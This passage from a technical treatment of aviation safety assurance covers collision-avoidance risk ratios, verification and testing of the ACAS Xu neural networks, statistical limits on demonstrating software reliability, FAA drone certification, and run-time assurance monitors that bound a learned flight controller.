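SORA's limits for the risk ratio range from 0.66 to 0.1. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) sets thresholds for drones up to 25 feet across, flying below 100 knots, that encounter crewed aircraft in low- and medium-risk airspace. The 2020 edition allowed at most 0.18 for intruders that broadcast their position and 0.30 for those that do not, which are harder to detect. ASTM's planned *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* would refine the ratios using newer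 research.

ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, measured how well pilots see each other, using eye-tracking glasses and staged encounters with 137 pilots. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) argues that a drone should be at least as safe as two pilots looking out for each other, because the pilot of a crewed aircraft usually can't see a small drone. If each of two pilots has a 40% chance of seeing the other in time, both fail in 36% of encounters, a risk ratio of about 0.36. A drone with a ratio of 0.60 would match one of these pilots, but an encounter between that drone and a crewed aircraft would be much less safe than one between two crewed aircraft.

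Developers cannot measure such ratios directly in flight tests, because they cannot stage thousands of near collisions. According to guidance from ASTM (2026), they instead fly enough tests to check their models of the system's parts, then use those models in the simulator. If a sensor performs worse in flight than in its model, the calculated risk ratio will be too low.

### Searching for the most probable failures

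Random simulation spends nearly all its time on encounters that end safely. To look for failures directly, Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing, which they applied to ACAS X in 2015. A search program controls whatever is random in the simulation, such as sensor errors, the pilot's delay and the intruder's manoeuvres. It gains points for causing a near collision and loses points for choosing improbable events. Over many attempts, it learns the most probable sequence of events that ends in a near collision.

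Suppose a near collision happens if the pilot responds late (1 chance in 50), the altitude reading is 100 feet off (1 in 100) and the intruder levels off just after the advice (1 in 200). If these events are independent, they coincide once in a million encounters, so a random simulation would need about a million runs to produce one case. An adaptive search can find it much sooner because it keeps the choices that bring the aircraft closer together. It would also rank this case above one that needs a billion-to-one coincidence, because it penalizes each event by the logarithm of its probability, and adding these penalties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

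Engineers can replay the failure and see what went wrong, which makes the method useful for improving a design. It does not measure how often failures happen overall. If it finds no failures, the system may be safe or the search may have missed them. "Most probable" means most probable under the model, so the search will rarely try an intruder manoeuvre that the model treats as very rare.

### What a network verifier does

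A verifier can determine whether a failure exists among infinitely many inputs. Most of these networks' units use a function called a ReLU, which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. If an engineer knows which units are passing on their input and which are outputting zero, the network reduces to linear equations.

Consider a network with one input *x* between 0 and 10 and the output ReLU(*x* − 2) − ReLU(*x* − 5). The claim is that the output never exceeds 3. Two units have four on-off combinations:

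- Both off: *x* is at most 2 and the output is 0.
- First on, second off: *x* is between 2 and 5 and the output is *x* − 2, which is at most 3.
- Both on: *x* is above 5 and the output is (*x* − 2) − (*x* − 5), which is always 3.
- First off, second on: *x* would have to be below 2 and above 5, which is impossible.

The claim is therefore true for every *x*, including values that no test would try.

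Each of the 45 networks has 300 units and so 2^300 combinations of on and off units, too many to check one at a time. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier that avoids checking most of them. An engineer specifies a set of encounters and a bad output, and the verifier searches the set for an encounter that produces that output. It first solves the linear equations while letting some units break the ReLU rule, then repairs those units one by one. If it has to repair the same unit repeatedly, it tries "on" and "off" as separate cases. It also narrows the range of each unit's possible values, which often settles the remaining units once it has split about 10% of them. If the verifier finds an encounter, engineers have a specific failure to examine. If it rules out every case, it has proved that no encounter in the set produces the bad output.

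Katz and colleagues tested ten properties.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network; violated in 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Each proved for 42 networks |
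| With a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| Three other checks for consistent advice in a region | Each proved for the 1 network tested |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network tested |
| With large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the network advises either "clear of conflict" or another weak left | Violated in the 1 network tested |

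The team judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. They treated the last violation as a real error, to be fixed by retraining. Boniol and colleagues later found that the table itself satisfies the violated property, which supports this judgement.

The table does not satisfy all ten properties, however. It violates the property about an intruder from the left if the previous advice was a right turn, and the property against strong turns at large vertical separation if the previous advice was a weak turn. Engineers therefore should not extend a proof about one network to the other 44. They also have to decide whether the table or the written property is wrong, because a verifier cannot determine which.

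Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates, so Katz and colleagues could not fully guarantee its proofs, although they monitored the rounding error. Reluplex can also be slow, taking about 110 hours of computing on the first property in the table.

### The network and the aircraft together

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice. Whether the aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories, because each turn changes their relative positions and headings, and therefore the next advice. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that nobody had proved that the 45 networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

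Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They first rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, so that a computer could run the networks on every possible input. Then they divided all near collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, a program calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led there. It repeated this step, going back one second at a time. If a path reached back to 10 nautical miles, where the system starts giving advice, the program had found a way for an encounter to end in a near collision.

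It found one in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such cases with the original networks, without rounding, and near collisions still happened. In one, an intruder is catching up from behind and the system's own aircraft is already moving clear of its path, but the system turns the aircraft back into it. In another, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder passes directly behind and its bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, two values that mean the same direction but are far apart as inputs to a network.

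Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system avoids collisions if its own aircraft flies at about 590 to 710 knots. Few drones fly that fast, and the proof does not cover the original networks. They found another near collision at 571 knots.

They also ran random simulations under the same assumptions, in batches of 1.5 million. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch found about 17 near collisions on average. With the aircraft also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so a single batch had about a 7% chance of finding any. Even 150 million simulations with both aircraft at the same height found no near collision in which the system's own aircraft was flying faster than 268 knots, whereas the backward search found one at 522 knots.

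These results rebut any claim in a safety case that the networks never cause a collision. They are less relevant to the risk ratio, because Bak and Tran gave every combination of speeds and angles equal weight, and real traffic seldom includes a 60-knot drone and a 700-knot intruder. However, a good risk ratio can hide collisions that the system itself creates, as in the encounter where the intruder comes from behind. Engineers can reveal these by reporting the near collisions that the system causes separately from those it fails to prevent.

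### Safety nets: storing the exceptions

Another approach is to store the right answer for every input the network gets wrong. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for HCAS, which advises turns, and VerticalCAS (VCAS), which advises climbs and descents. Both are simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X.

The team trained 40 networks for HCAS and 9 for VCAS on every point in the reference tables, then compared each network's advice with the table's at every point. Where the two differed, the team stored the table's advice in a small list of exceptions called the safety net. In flight, the system rounds the encounter to the nearest point and uses the stored advice if that point is in the list. Otherwise, it uses the network's advice. Unlike a run-time monitor, which must detect problems as they happen, the list contains every disagreement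 with the table before take-off.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the tables | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Testing the networks on their training data is reasonable here because the table contains every input they will receive after rounding. Normally, this overlap would invalidate the test. The combined system makes no errors relative to the table at those points, so the generalisation bound that EASA requests is exact.

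That guarantee does not cover encounters between the points. If the 41 bearings in HCAS are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, rounding the bearing can then shift its position almost 800 feet to one side, which is more than the horizontal distance that defines a near collision. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net, from 2021, that used verifiers to prove agreement over whole regions instead of points, but it covered only one pair of speeds. In either design, the system also reproduces any bad advice in the table.

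The safety nets save less memory than a comparison with ACAS X suggests. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with at least 4 GiB for ACAS X, but that table covers a much larger range of encounters and stores a score for every kind of advice. A plain table with one byte of advice for each point would need about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets that were built. The team estimates that tighter storage would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. Compression matters more for the full ACAS Xu range, which would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, but nobody has yet built a safety net of that size.

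Boniol and colleagues turn the table into a decision diagram rather than a neural network. The diagram is a series of yes-or-no questions about the encounter that stores identical branches only once. This reduced five tables of 944 megabytes each to less than 3 megabytes apiece without changing any advice. The diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to choose advice when several intruders are near, so they handle only one intruder at a time. For that case, though, they reproduce the table's advice exactly and are small enough to carry on board, which removes much of the reason to use a learned component.

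### A camera image has no reference table

The survey drone's camera network would be much harder to check in these ways. No table gives the right answer for every possible image, so engineers cannot list the network's errors and store corrections.

*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the verifier Reluplex to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image and are common in camera systems. But the engineer still has to describe the bad case in mathematics. An engineer can express "the intruder is directly ahead" as a range of bearings, but has no such formula for "the image contains a glider". Only local proofs are therefore possible, and these cover only small changes to a single image.

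Simulation is more useful if engineers separate the camera from the rest of the system. Once the camera has estimated an intruder's position, the rest of the system works with a few numbers, so the methods used for ACAS X apply. Engineers can represent the camera by its measured chance of detecting an aircraft at each distance and simulate millions of encounters.

This shortcut can fail if detection errors are related. Suppose the camera detects an intruder in half of all images and takes ten images during an approach. If detection in each image is independent, the drone detects the intruder at least once in 99.9% of encounters. If the camera instead always detects half of all aircraft and never detects the other half, the drone detects the intruder in only 50% of encounters. Both cameras would get the same score on a set of single images. Developers therefore need recordings of complete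 approaches, with enough variety in aircraft, light and background to show which errors persist.

### When new kinds of traffic appear

A risk ratio applies only to the mixture of encounters used to calculate it. A system might have a ratio of 0.05 against light aeroplanes and 0.60 against delivery drones, which turn more sharply. If drones account for 5% of the near collisions that would happen without the system, the overall ratio is 0.0775, within SORA's strictest limit of 0.1. If they account for half, the same system has an overall ratio of 0.325.

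Analysts can recalculate the ratio for a new mix of aircraft if the simulations already include every kind of aircraft in it. But they have few tracks from which to model an aircraft that has just entered service. NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024), a report on tests of three sensors, concludes that each combination of sensor, drone and traffic needs its own assessment.

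A standard can depend heavily on today's traffic. The ASTM specification, for example, assumes that a drone meets a light crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. It defines how to measure the risk of collision between two drones but leaves the thresholds to future work. If both drones have avoidance systems, each responds to the other's manoeuvres. An encounter model built from recordings of aircraft without such systems does not include those responses.

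The ACAS X table is based on assumptions about how intruders move. If engineers use the same assumptions to compute the table and to generate the test encounters, a mistake in them will affect both, and the system may score well in simulation because it is avoiding the traffic it was designed for. Testing against recorded encounters that were not used in the design can expose the mistake, but only after the new traffic has flown long enough for such encounters to be recorded.

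## From a safety target to test cases and flight hours

Standards limit the risk ratio of a collision-avoidance system, so its developers know what figure their simulations have to meet. Developers of a camera system that detects obstacles on a runway have no such standard. They have to start from the safety target for the whole aircraft, calculate how often the camera system may fail, and then work out how much testing would show that it stays within that limit.

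### Dividing up the target

Take an invented example. A camera and its neural network watch the runway during landing and warn the crew of obstacles, such as a vehicle or a stray animal. Suppose that an obstacle is present on one landing in 10,000, and that a crew without a warning fails to act in time on one such landing in ten. The target is at most one accident of this kind per billion landings. An accident needs an obstacle, a missing warning and a crew that fails to act. If *p* is the chance that the system misses an obstacle, the target requires

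1/10,000 × *p* × 1/10 ≤ 1/1,000,000,000

so *p* may be at most 1 in 10,000. That is 100,000 times easier to meet than one in a billion, because obstacles are rare and crews usually see them.

The multiplication is valid only if the crew's failures are unrelated to the camera's. Low sun on a wet runway can dazzle both. If crews fail to act in half of the cases the camera misses instead of a tenth, there will be five accidents per billion landings even though the network meets its requirement. Crews may also look out less carefully once they trust the warning. The figure for obstacles can be wrong too. At an airfield where animals stray onto the runway once in 1,000 landings, the same system would have ten accidents per billion landings. Each figure therefore needs its own claim and evidence in the safety case.

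### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. In the example, a detector that never gives a warning is right on 9,999 landings out of 10,000, so it is 99.99% accurate even though it misses every obstacle. A detector that misses one obstacle in 10,000 and gives a false warning on one clear landing in 1,000 is only 99.9% accurate but far safer. The accuracy score depends almost entirely on false warnings because clear runways outnumber blocked ones by 9,999 to 1.

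Developers therefore need separate limits for missed obstacles and false warnings. At one false warning per 1,000 landings, crews get ten false warnings for every real one, and each false one may lead them to break off a safe landing. The calculation above assumes that crews always act on a warning, but they may stop doing so after enough false ones.

Accuracy on single images also ignores time. A detection counts as correct even if it comes too late for the crew to act.

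### The emergency braking study

Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center derives requirements for a more detailed system in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. The system uses a forward-facing camera on the aircraft and a network trained to find No Entry signs at airports. The system can warn the crew or brake automatically, but Pai analyses only the warning.

The derivation depends on how much time the network has to detect a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. At that speed, it travels 46 metres during a pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The network processes 12 images in that time.

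Pai reduces the required behaviour to a count. Each image of a sign is either a hit or a miss, and conventional software confirms the sign if enough of the last 12 images are hits, in any order.

The target comes from the safety assessment. Pilots are still expected to see the signs themselves, so the assessment classifies failure of the warning as a minor failure condition, with a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours. Over an average flight of four hours, that allows 4 failures per 1,000 flights. The assessment uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it, and assigns a tenth of the total, 4 per 10,000 flights, to signs that the learned component misses. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so the component may miss each one with a probability of at most 2 in 10,000.

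If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of exactly *i* misses in 12 images is

C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12−*i*)

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. Pai requires at least six hits, so the component fails if there are seven or more misses. Adding the terms from seven to 12 gives 2 in 10,000 when *p* is 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 10%, for which the sum is about 5 in 100,000. A network that misses one image in ten would then miss only one sign in 20,000.

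Requiring fewer hits would permit a worse network but also make false warnings more likely. An earlier assessment of the same system required five hits and allowed the network to miss 19% of images, based on an approximate formula. Under the exact formula, that design would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the target.

The last step is to calculate how many images the test needs. Pai sets the allowed error in measuring the miss rate at 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between 12.4% and 10%. Hoeffding's inequality, which EASA also lets developers use for generalisation, then gives 26,393 independent images at 99.9% confidence.

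To keep the example simple, Pai assumes that the camera works, that nothing else at the airport looks like a No Entry sign, and that no data are corrupted on the way to the network. Pai also leaves false warnings out of the derivation, and acknowledges that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. The assumption that the 12 images are independent has the largest effect.

### Twelve images of one sign

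The aircraft moves about 1.5 metres from one image to the next, while the sign, the light and the dirt on the lens stay the same. The network is frozen and has no memory of earlier images, so two nearly identical images usually produce the same result. If faded paint or glare makes it miss the sign in the first image, it will probably miss it in the second too. Whether it detects a sign depends mainly on which sign the aircraft happens to meet and in what light, and these are the same for all 12 images.

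Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. A group of *m* equally correlated images gives as much information about the average miss rate as

*m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, 12 images are worth 12/10.9, or 1.1.

The effect on safety can be large. Suppose the network never detects the most faded 1% of signs and misses 9% of the images of the rest. It misses just under 10% of images overall, so it meets the requirement for single images. But it misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the target.

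Pai recognises that successive images are not independent, but defends the assumption on the grounds that it serves only to set the requirements. Developers must then verify the network on real sequences of images, and also verify the original requirement that the component misses at most 2 signs in 10,000. This defence is sound as far as verification goes, but it means that the 10% figure is a design goal and not a sufficient condition for safety. The network that never detects faded signs meets that goal but fails the original requirement.

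To be independent, the 26,393 test images would also have to come from about as many separate approaches to signs. Developers who filmed that many approaches could simply count the signs the whole component missed.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails on each independent test with probability *p*. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To find the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

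e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln(20) ≈ 3

After *n* tests without a failure, the failure probability *p* is at most about 3/*n*. If it were higher, at least 95% of such test series would have included a failure. Likewise, after *n* flight hours without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n* per hour.

Showing that the system meets a limit of 2 in 10,000 for the No Entry signs takes about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign. For the invented runway camera, a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters with obstacles. An obstacle appears once in 10,000 landings, so collecting that many encounters in ordinary service would take about 300 million landings. The developers would have to stage the encounters or simulate them. Staging 20 a day would take about four years, and simulation would require showing that the simulated images are realistic enough.

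A system that only just meets its target will probably fail this test.

| True chance of missing an obstacle | Chance of 30,000 encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

Developers therefore need a system about ten times better than the target to have a good chance of showing that it meets the target. Before testing, they can choose a plan that allows for misses, but it requires more encounters, about 47,000 to allow one miss and 63,000 to allow two. If they retrain the network after a miss, they have a different network, and the earlier encounters may no longer count as evidence for it.

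### A billion hours

For a failure rate of one per billion flight hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure. A single aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years.

The target is not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year life, it means a chance of about one in ten that such a failure ever happens. The fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours in that time. If it retired without a single such failure, its whole history would support an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 per 100 million hours, which is still 30 times the target.

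In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center worked out similar figures in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, the average time to a failure would be 10 billion hours, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They then examined ways a developer might hope to avoid such a test.

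One approach is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after programmers had removed one bug to 0.08% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But bugs take longer to find as failures become rarer, and finding the 23rd would take an average of 340,000 years.

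Testing faster than real time helps if the software receives inputs rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that gets one input per day needs 1.3 years of testing. Flight-control software, including a network that moves the control surfaces, handles ten or more inputs per second, and at ten per second the testing takes 1.14 million years. The runway camera is closer to the one-input-per-day case, because each encounter counts as one outcome and encounters are rare.

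Developers could also install three separately written programs and use the majority output. Suppose each program fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs, or about once in 100 million hours at one run per second. If the failures are related, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson suggested that such failures are related. They had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing cannot rule out dependence that causes joint failures more rarely. Suppose that single versions fail once in 100,000 hours and pairs fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than if they were independent. A century of continuous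 testing would probably not include one joint failure. The problem is at least as serious for two neural networks trained on the same images, since both may miss white gliders if the images include too few of them.

Butler and Finelli concluded that developers must either accept lower reliability targets or give up trying to prove reliability by experiment. They also predicted that disasters would become more frequent without a major change in methods. That has not happened for airliner software. But its good record accumulated in service, so nobody could have used it to approve the first aircraft.

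DO-178C, civil aviation's standard for conventional software, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements made during development. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the reason given, that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, does recommend statistical testing for the most critical software, although it states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

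### What an assessor must already believe

The calculations so far use only the test results. Bayesian statistics also uses what an assessor believed before the tests. The assessor assigns probabilities to different failure rates, then revises those probabilities as results come in.

Littlewood and Strigini begin with an assessor who has no prior opinion. After *t* hours without a failure, this assessor's probability that the software will run for a further *s* hours without one is

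*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the software has a 99% chance of completing the next ten-hour flight but only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. For a 50% chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing. The same starting point gives an upper limit of 3/*t* on the failure rate at 95% confidence after *t* failure-free hours, so the two approaches agree when the assessor has no other evidence.

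An assessor with good reasons for confidence can start higher. In the simplest version of their model, the probability becomes

(*b* + *t*) / (*b* + *t* + *s*)

where *b* works like a credit of failure-free hours that the assessor gives the software before the test begins. To claim an even chance of lasting a million hours after a test of 1,000, the assessor needs a credit of 999,000. The test then supplies 0.1% of the claim and prior belief supplies the rest.

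Such a belief could come from the developer's record. If a development method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier projects, and the assessor had no opinion before that, the chance of success on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, leaving an 8% chance of failure. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

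Mathematical proof can also add confidence, but a proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining test results, proof and past experience makes a stronger case than any of them alone, though Littlewood and Strigini judged that the improvement would not be dramatic.

Strigini, Littlewood, the computer scientist John Rushby and others later developed a more hopeful reply. The assessor needs to believe only that the software probably has no dangerous fault, rather than that it has a particular, tiny failure rate. Software without such a fault will not fail dangerously, however long the fleet flies. If the assessor is 90% sure that there is no such fault, the chance of any dangerous failure in the fleet's whole life is at most 10%, which is about what the target of one per billion hours allows for 1,000 aircraft.

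Failure-free testing then adds to the confidence. Let *q* be the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and suppose that otherwise it fails at a rate of *x* per hour. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next hour is about

(1 − *q*) *x* e^(−*xt*) / [*q* + (1 − *q*) e^(−*xt*)]

A cautious assessor uses the value of *x* that makes this largest, which is roughly one failure in *t* hours. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a much lower one would add little risk in the next hour. The table gives the failure-free time needed to bring the result down to one in a billion.

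| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 280 million |
| 90% | 39 million |
| 99% | 3.7 million |
| 99.99% | 37,000 |

Only the last figure is practical before an aircraft enters service, and 99.99% is very high confidence. Under the formula for past projects, even 99% would require 98 successes in 98 projects, with each project producing software known to have no dangerous fault.

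This reply suits small conventional programs, which can be free of faults. It helps little with a camera network, because nobody believes such a network never makes mistakes. Pai's requirements allow the network to miss one image in ten. The collision-avoidance networks with stored exceptions come closest to being fault-free, but only in the sense that they agree with their reference table.

Like the generalisation bounds, both the Bayesian and the ordinary calculations hold only for the mix of inputs in the test. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

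### Small drones and flight hours

Flight tests can demonstrate more modest targets. For some small drones, the FAA has accepted durability and reliability testing, in which the applicant flies the drone under its intended conditions until it has flown enough hours without a serious failure. The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* calls this process the first of its kind in the world and lists ten designs for which the agency proposed criteria in November 2020.

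The Wingcopter 198 US is a delivery drone weighing up to 53 pounds. The FAA's final airworthiness criteria for it, in the Federal Register (2022), require tests across all the conditions in which the drone is meant to operate, with each pilot supervising as many drones as the design allows, which could be 20. The pilots must not need exceptional skill. During the tests, no failure may cause the drone to lose control, leave its permitted area, fail to complete its flight or make an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. A parachute landing outside that area also counts as a failure. When a commenter asked what percentage of failures would be acceptable, the FAA answered that no failures would be.

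EASA suggested that the FAA also require a structured development process for critical software. The FAA declined, saying that its tests evaluate the drone as a whole and that the drone is low-risk. Regulators rely on the development process for airliners because tests cannot show that an airliner meets the safety target. The FAA relies on tests for small drones instead, so an applicant need not follow DO-178C.

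The FAA first proposed to base the amount of testing on the population density along the route. After receiving comments, it tied the testing to the operating environment the applicant describes, because density can be misleading. A drone may cross a city above an almost empty strip of parkland, or fly over an industrial area where few people live but many work. The agency says, for example, that a drone used for farm work in the country will need fewer hours of testing than the same drone delivering parcels in a city.

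The criteria do not specify how many flight hours are required. The FAA agrees on a method with each applicant and records it in an issue paper, so there is no general figure.

Under the zero-failure rule, the number of test hours should depend strongly on how many people are below the aircraft. In another invented example, the target is at most one death on the ground per million flight hours, and a crashing drone kills anyone within an area of 10 square metres. Over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.0005 people on average, so the drone may crash once in 500 hours, and demonstrating this takes 1,500 hours without a crash. Over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it may crash only once in 50,000 hours, and the test takes 150,000 hours. If nine in ten of the town's people are indoors and protected, the test takes 15,000 hours.

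EASA also pointed out that a long test makes it harder to change the design. An industry guide for planning these tests, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), assumes that the manufacturer has finished development and is testing a stable system. A developer who expects to retrain a network every few months would struggle to meet that condition.

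### What the Matternet M2 approval showed

The Matternet M2, a quadcopter that carries up to 2 kilograms for up to 20 kilometres, was the first drone to earn an FAA type certificate (O'Connor, *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate*). In 2020 the FAA had only cleared the drone to begin durability and reliability testing, so the headline of Muir (2020), *FAA certifies Matternet M2*, was more than two years early. The agency published the final criteria in February 2022, and Matternet announced the certificate that September. According to Aviation Week's *FAA Awards Type Certification For Matternet M2 Drone*, the evaluation took four years.

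The approval showed that a small drone can get a type certificate by a route that relies on flight testing, but also that the route is slow. It was slow for later applicants too. Wing applied for a certificate for its Hummingbird delivery drone in September 2018, and the criteria the FAA (2024) issued for it took effect more than five years later.

For routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, the agency has proposed a different system, Part 108. Manufacturers would show that they meet industry standards and receive an "airworthiness acceptance" instead of a type certificate, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The final rule was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The proposal would also make some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position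 give way to drones. This would shift part of the duty to avoid collisions from the drone's equipment to pilots, who can seldom see a small drone.

The M2 certificate is weak evidence about learned components. Under the Wingcopter criteria, which come from the same batch, applicants have to demonstrate that the drone can avoid other aircraft only if they ask for approval of that function. Otherwise, the FAA relies on limits on where the drone may fly.

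Flight hours are also a poor measure of a detector. Motors and batteries work throughout every flight, so every hour tests them, but a detector's ability to spot other aircraft is tested only when one is nearby. Suppose a drone flies eight hours a day and meets a crewed aircraft once every four days, the highest average rate assumed in ASTM's specification for avoidance systems. In 1,000 hours it will have about 31 encounters. Even if its camera detects the other aircraft every time, by the zero-failure rule its true miss rate could still be almost 10%.

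## Limiting the learned component in flight

No practical amount of testing can show that a learned component makes a dangerous error less than once in a billion hours. Designers can instead assume that it will make such errors and try to stop them from causing an accident. In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted function during flight and switches to a trusted backup when the aircraft gets too close to a limit. According to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on drafting the main standard for this method, control engineers proposed the idea in 1998, and the computer scientist Lui Sha later described it as using simplicity to control complexity.

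With this arrangement, the safety case has to show that the monitor detects danger in time and that the backup works, instead of showing that the network rarely errs. The monitor and the backup can both be small conventional programs, which engineers can trace and test in the usual way.

### The parts and the switching rule

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) covers any function that lacks the usual aviation assurance, whether or not it is learned. Four trusted parts surround the function. Suppose a neural network steers the survey drone, which must stay inside a square field with one-kilometre sides.

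- The input manager checks sensor data before the other trusted parts use them. If the satellite position jumps 500 metres in a second while the drone is flying at 20 metres per second, it marks the position as invalid.
- The safety monitor compares the drone's position and speed with set limits.
- The switch passes on commands from one source at a time, normally the network.
- The recovery function, or backup, brakes the drone and makes it hover.

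The monitor uses two limits. The outer limit is the edge of the field, and if the drone crosses it, the arrangement has failed. At the inner limit, called the trigger threshold, the monitor switches to the backup. The distance between the two limits has to be long enough for the drone to stop.

Suppose the drone is flying straight towards the edge at 20 metres per second. The monitor takes up to 1 second to detect that the drone has passed the threshold, because it waits for several position readings in case one is faulty. Switching and starting to brake take another half second, so the drone covers 30 metres before it slows down. Braking at 3 metres per second squared then takes 20²/(2 × 3), or 67 metres. The measured position may be wrong by 5 metres. The threshold must therefore be about 102 metres from the edge.

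This assumes that the drone holds its speed during the delay, but the network is still in control and may be making the drone speed up. If the drone accelerates at 4 metres per second squared for the full 1.5 seconds, it reaches 26 metres per second, covers 34.5 metres before braking and needs another 113 metres to stop. The threshold then has to be 152 metres from the edge.

With that margin on every side, the network may use only 48% of the field. Cutting the detection delay to half a second would reduce the margin to 123 metres, but the monitor would have less time to recognise a faulty reading and would make more unnecessary switches. The monitor could also recalculate the threshold from the drone's speed and direction, so that a drone flying slowly along the edge could get closer to it. ASTM allows this but warns that moving limits may be imprecise and need a margin of their own.

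The designer also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If the network steers the drone toward the edge every time it regains control, control will keep switching between the network and the backup. The monitor could wait until the drone is 50 metres inside the threshold before returning control, and leave the backup in control after a second switch to it.

A monitor and a backup protect the aircraft only in conditions where the monitor can detect the danger and the backup can deal with it. If a drone can brake as calculated only in winds up to 10 metres per second, it is unprotected at 12, even if the monitor works perfectly. The standard requires designers to identify those conditions and keep the aircraft within them.

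### How far the monitor and backup must be trusted

The trusted parts (the monitor, switch and backup) need the assurance level that the function would otherwise need. Nagarajan and colleagues would require level A for these parts if the network's failure could be catastrophic. This might let a learned component contribute to a level A function, although the draft international standard for learned components goes only up to level C.

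*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) sets out what current development rules would require in that case. The learned component would still have to reach level C. The monitor would have to detect all of the learned component's failure conditions correctly in all operating conditions, and no failure of the learned component could be allowed to disable the monitor. Running the monitor on a separate computer can help with the last requirement, but Fenn and colleagues doubt that designers can meet the other two.

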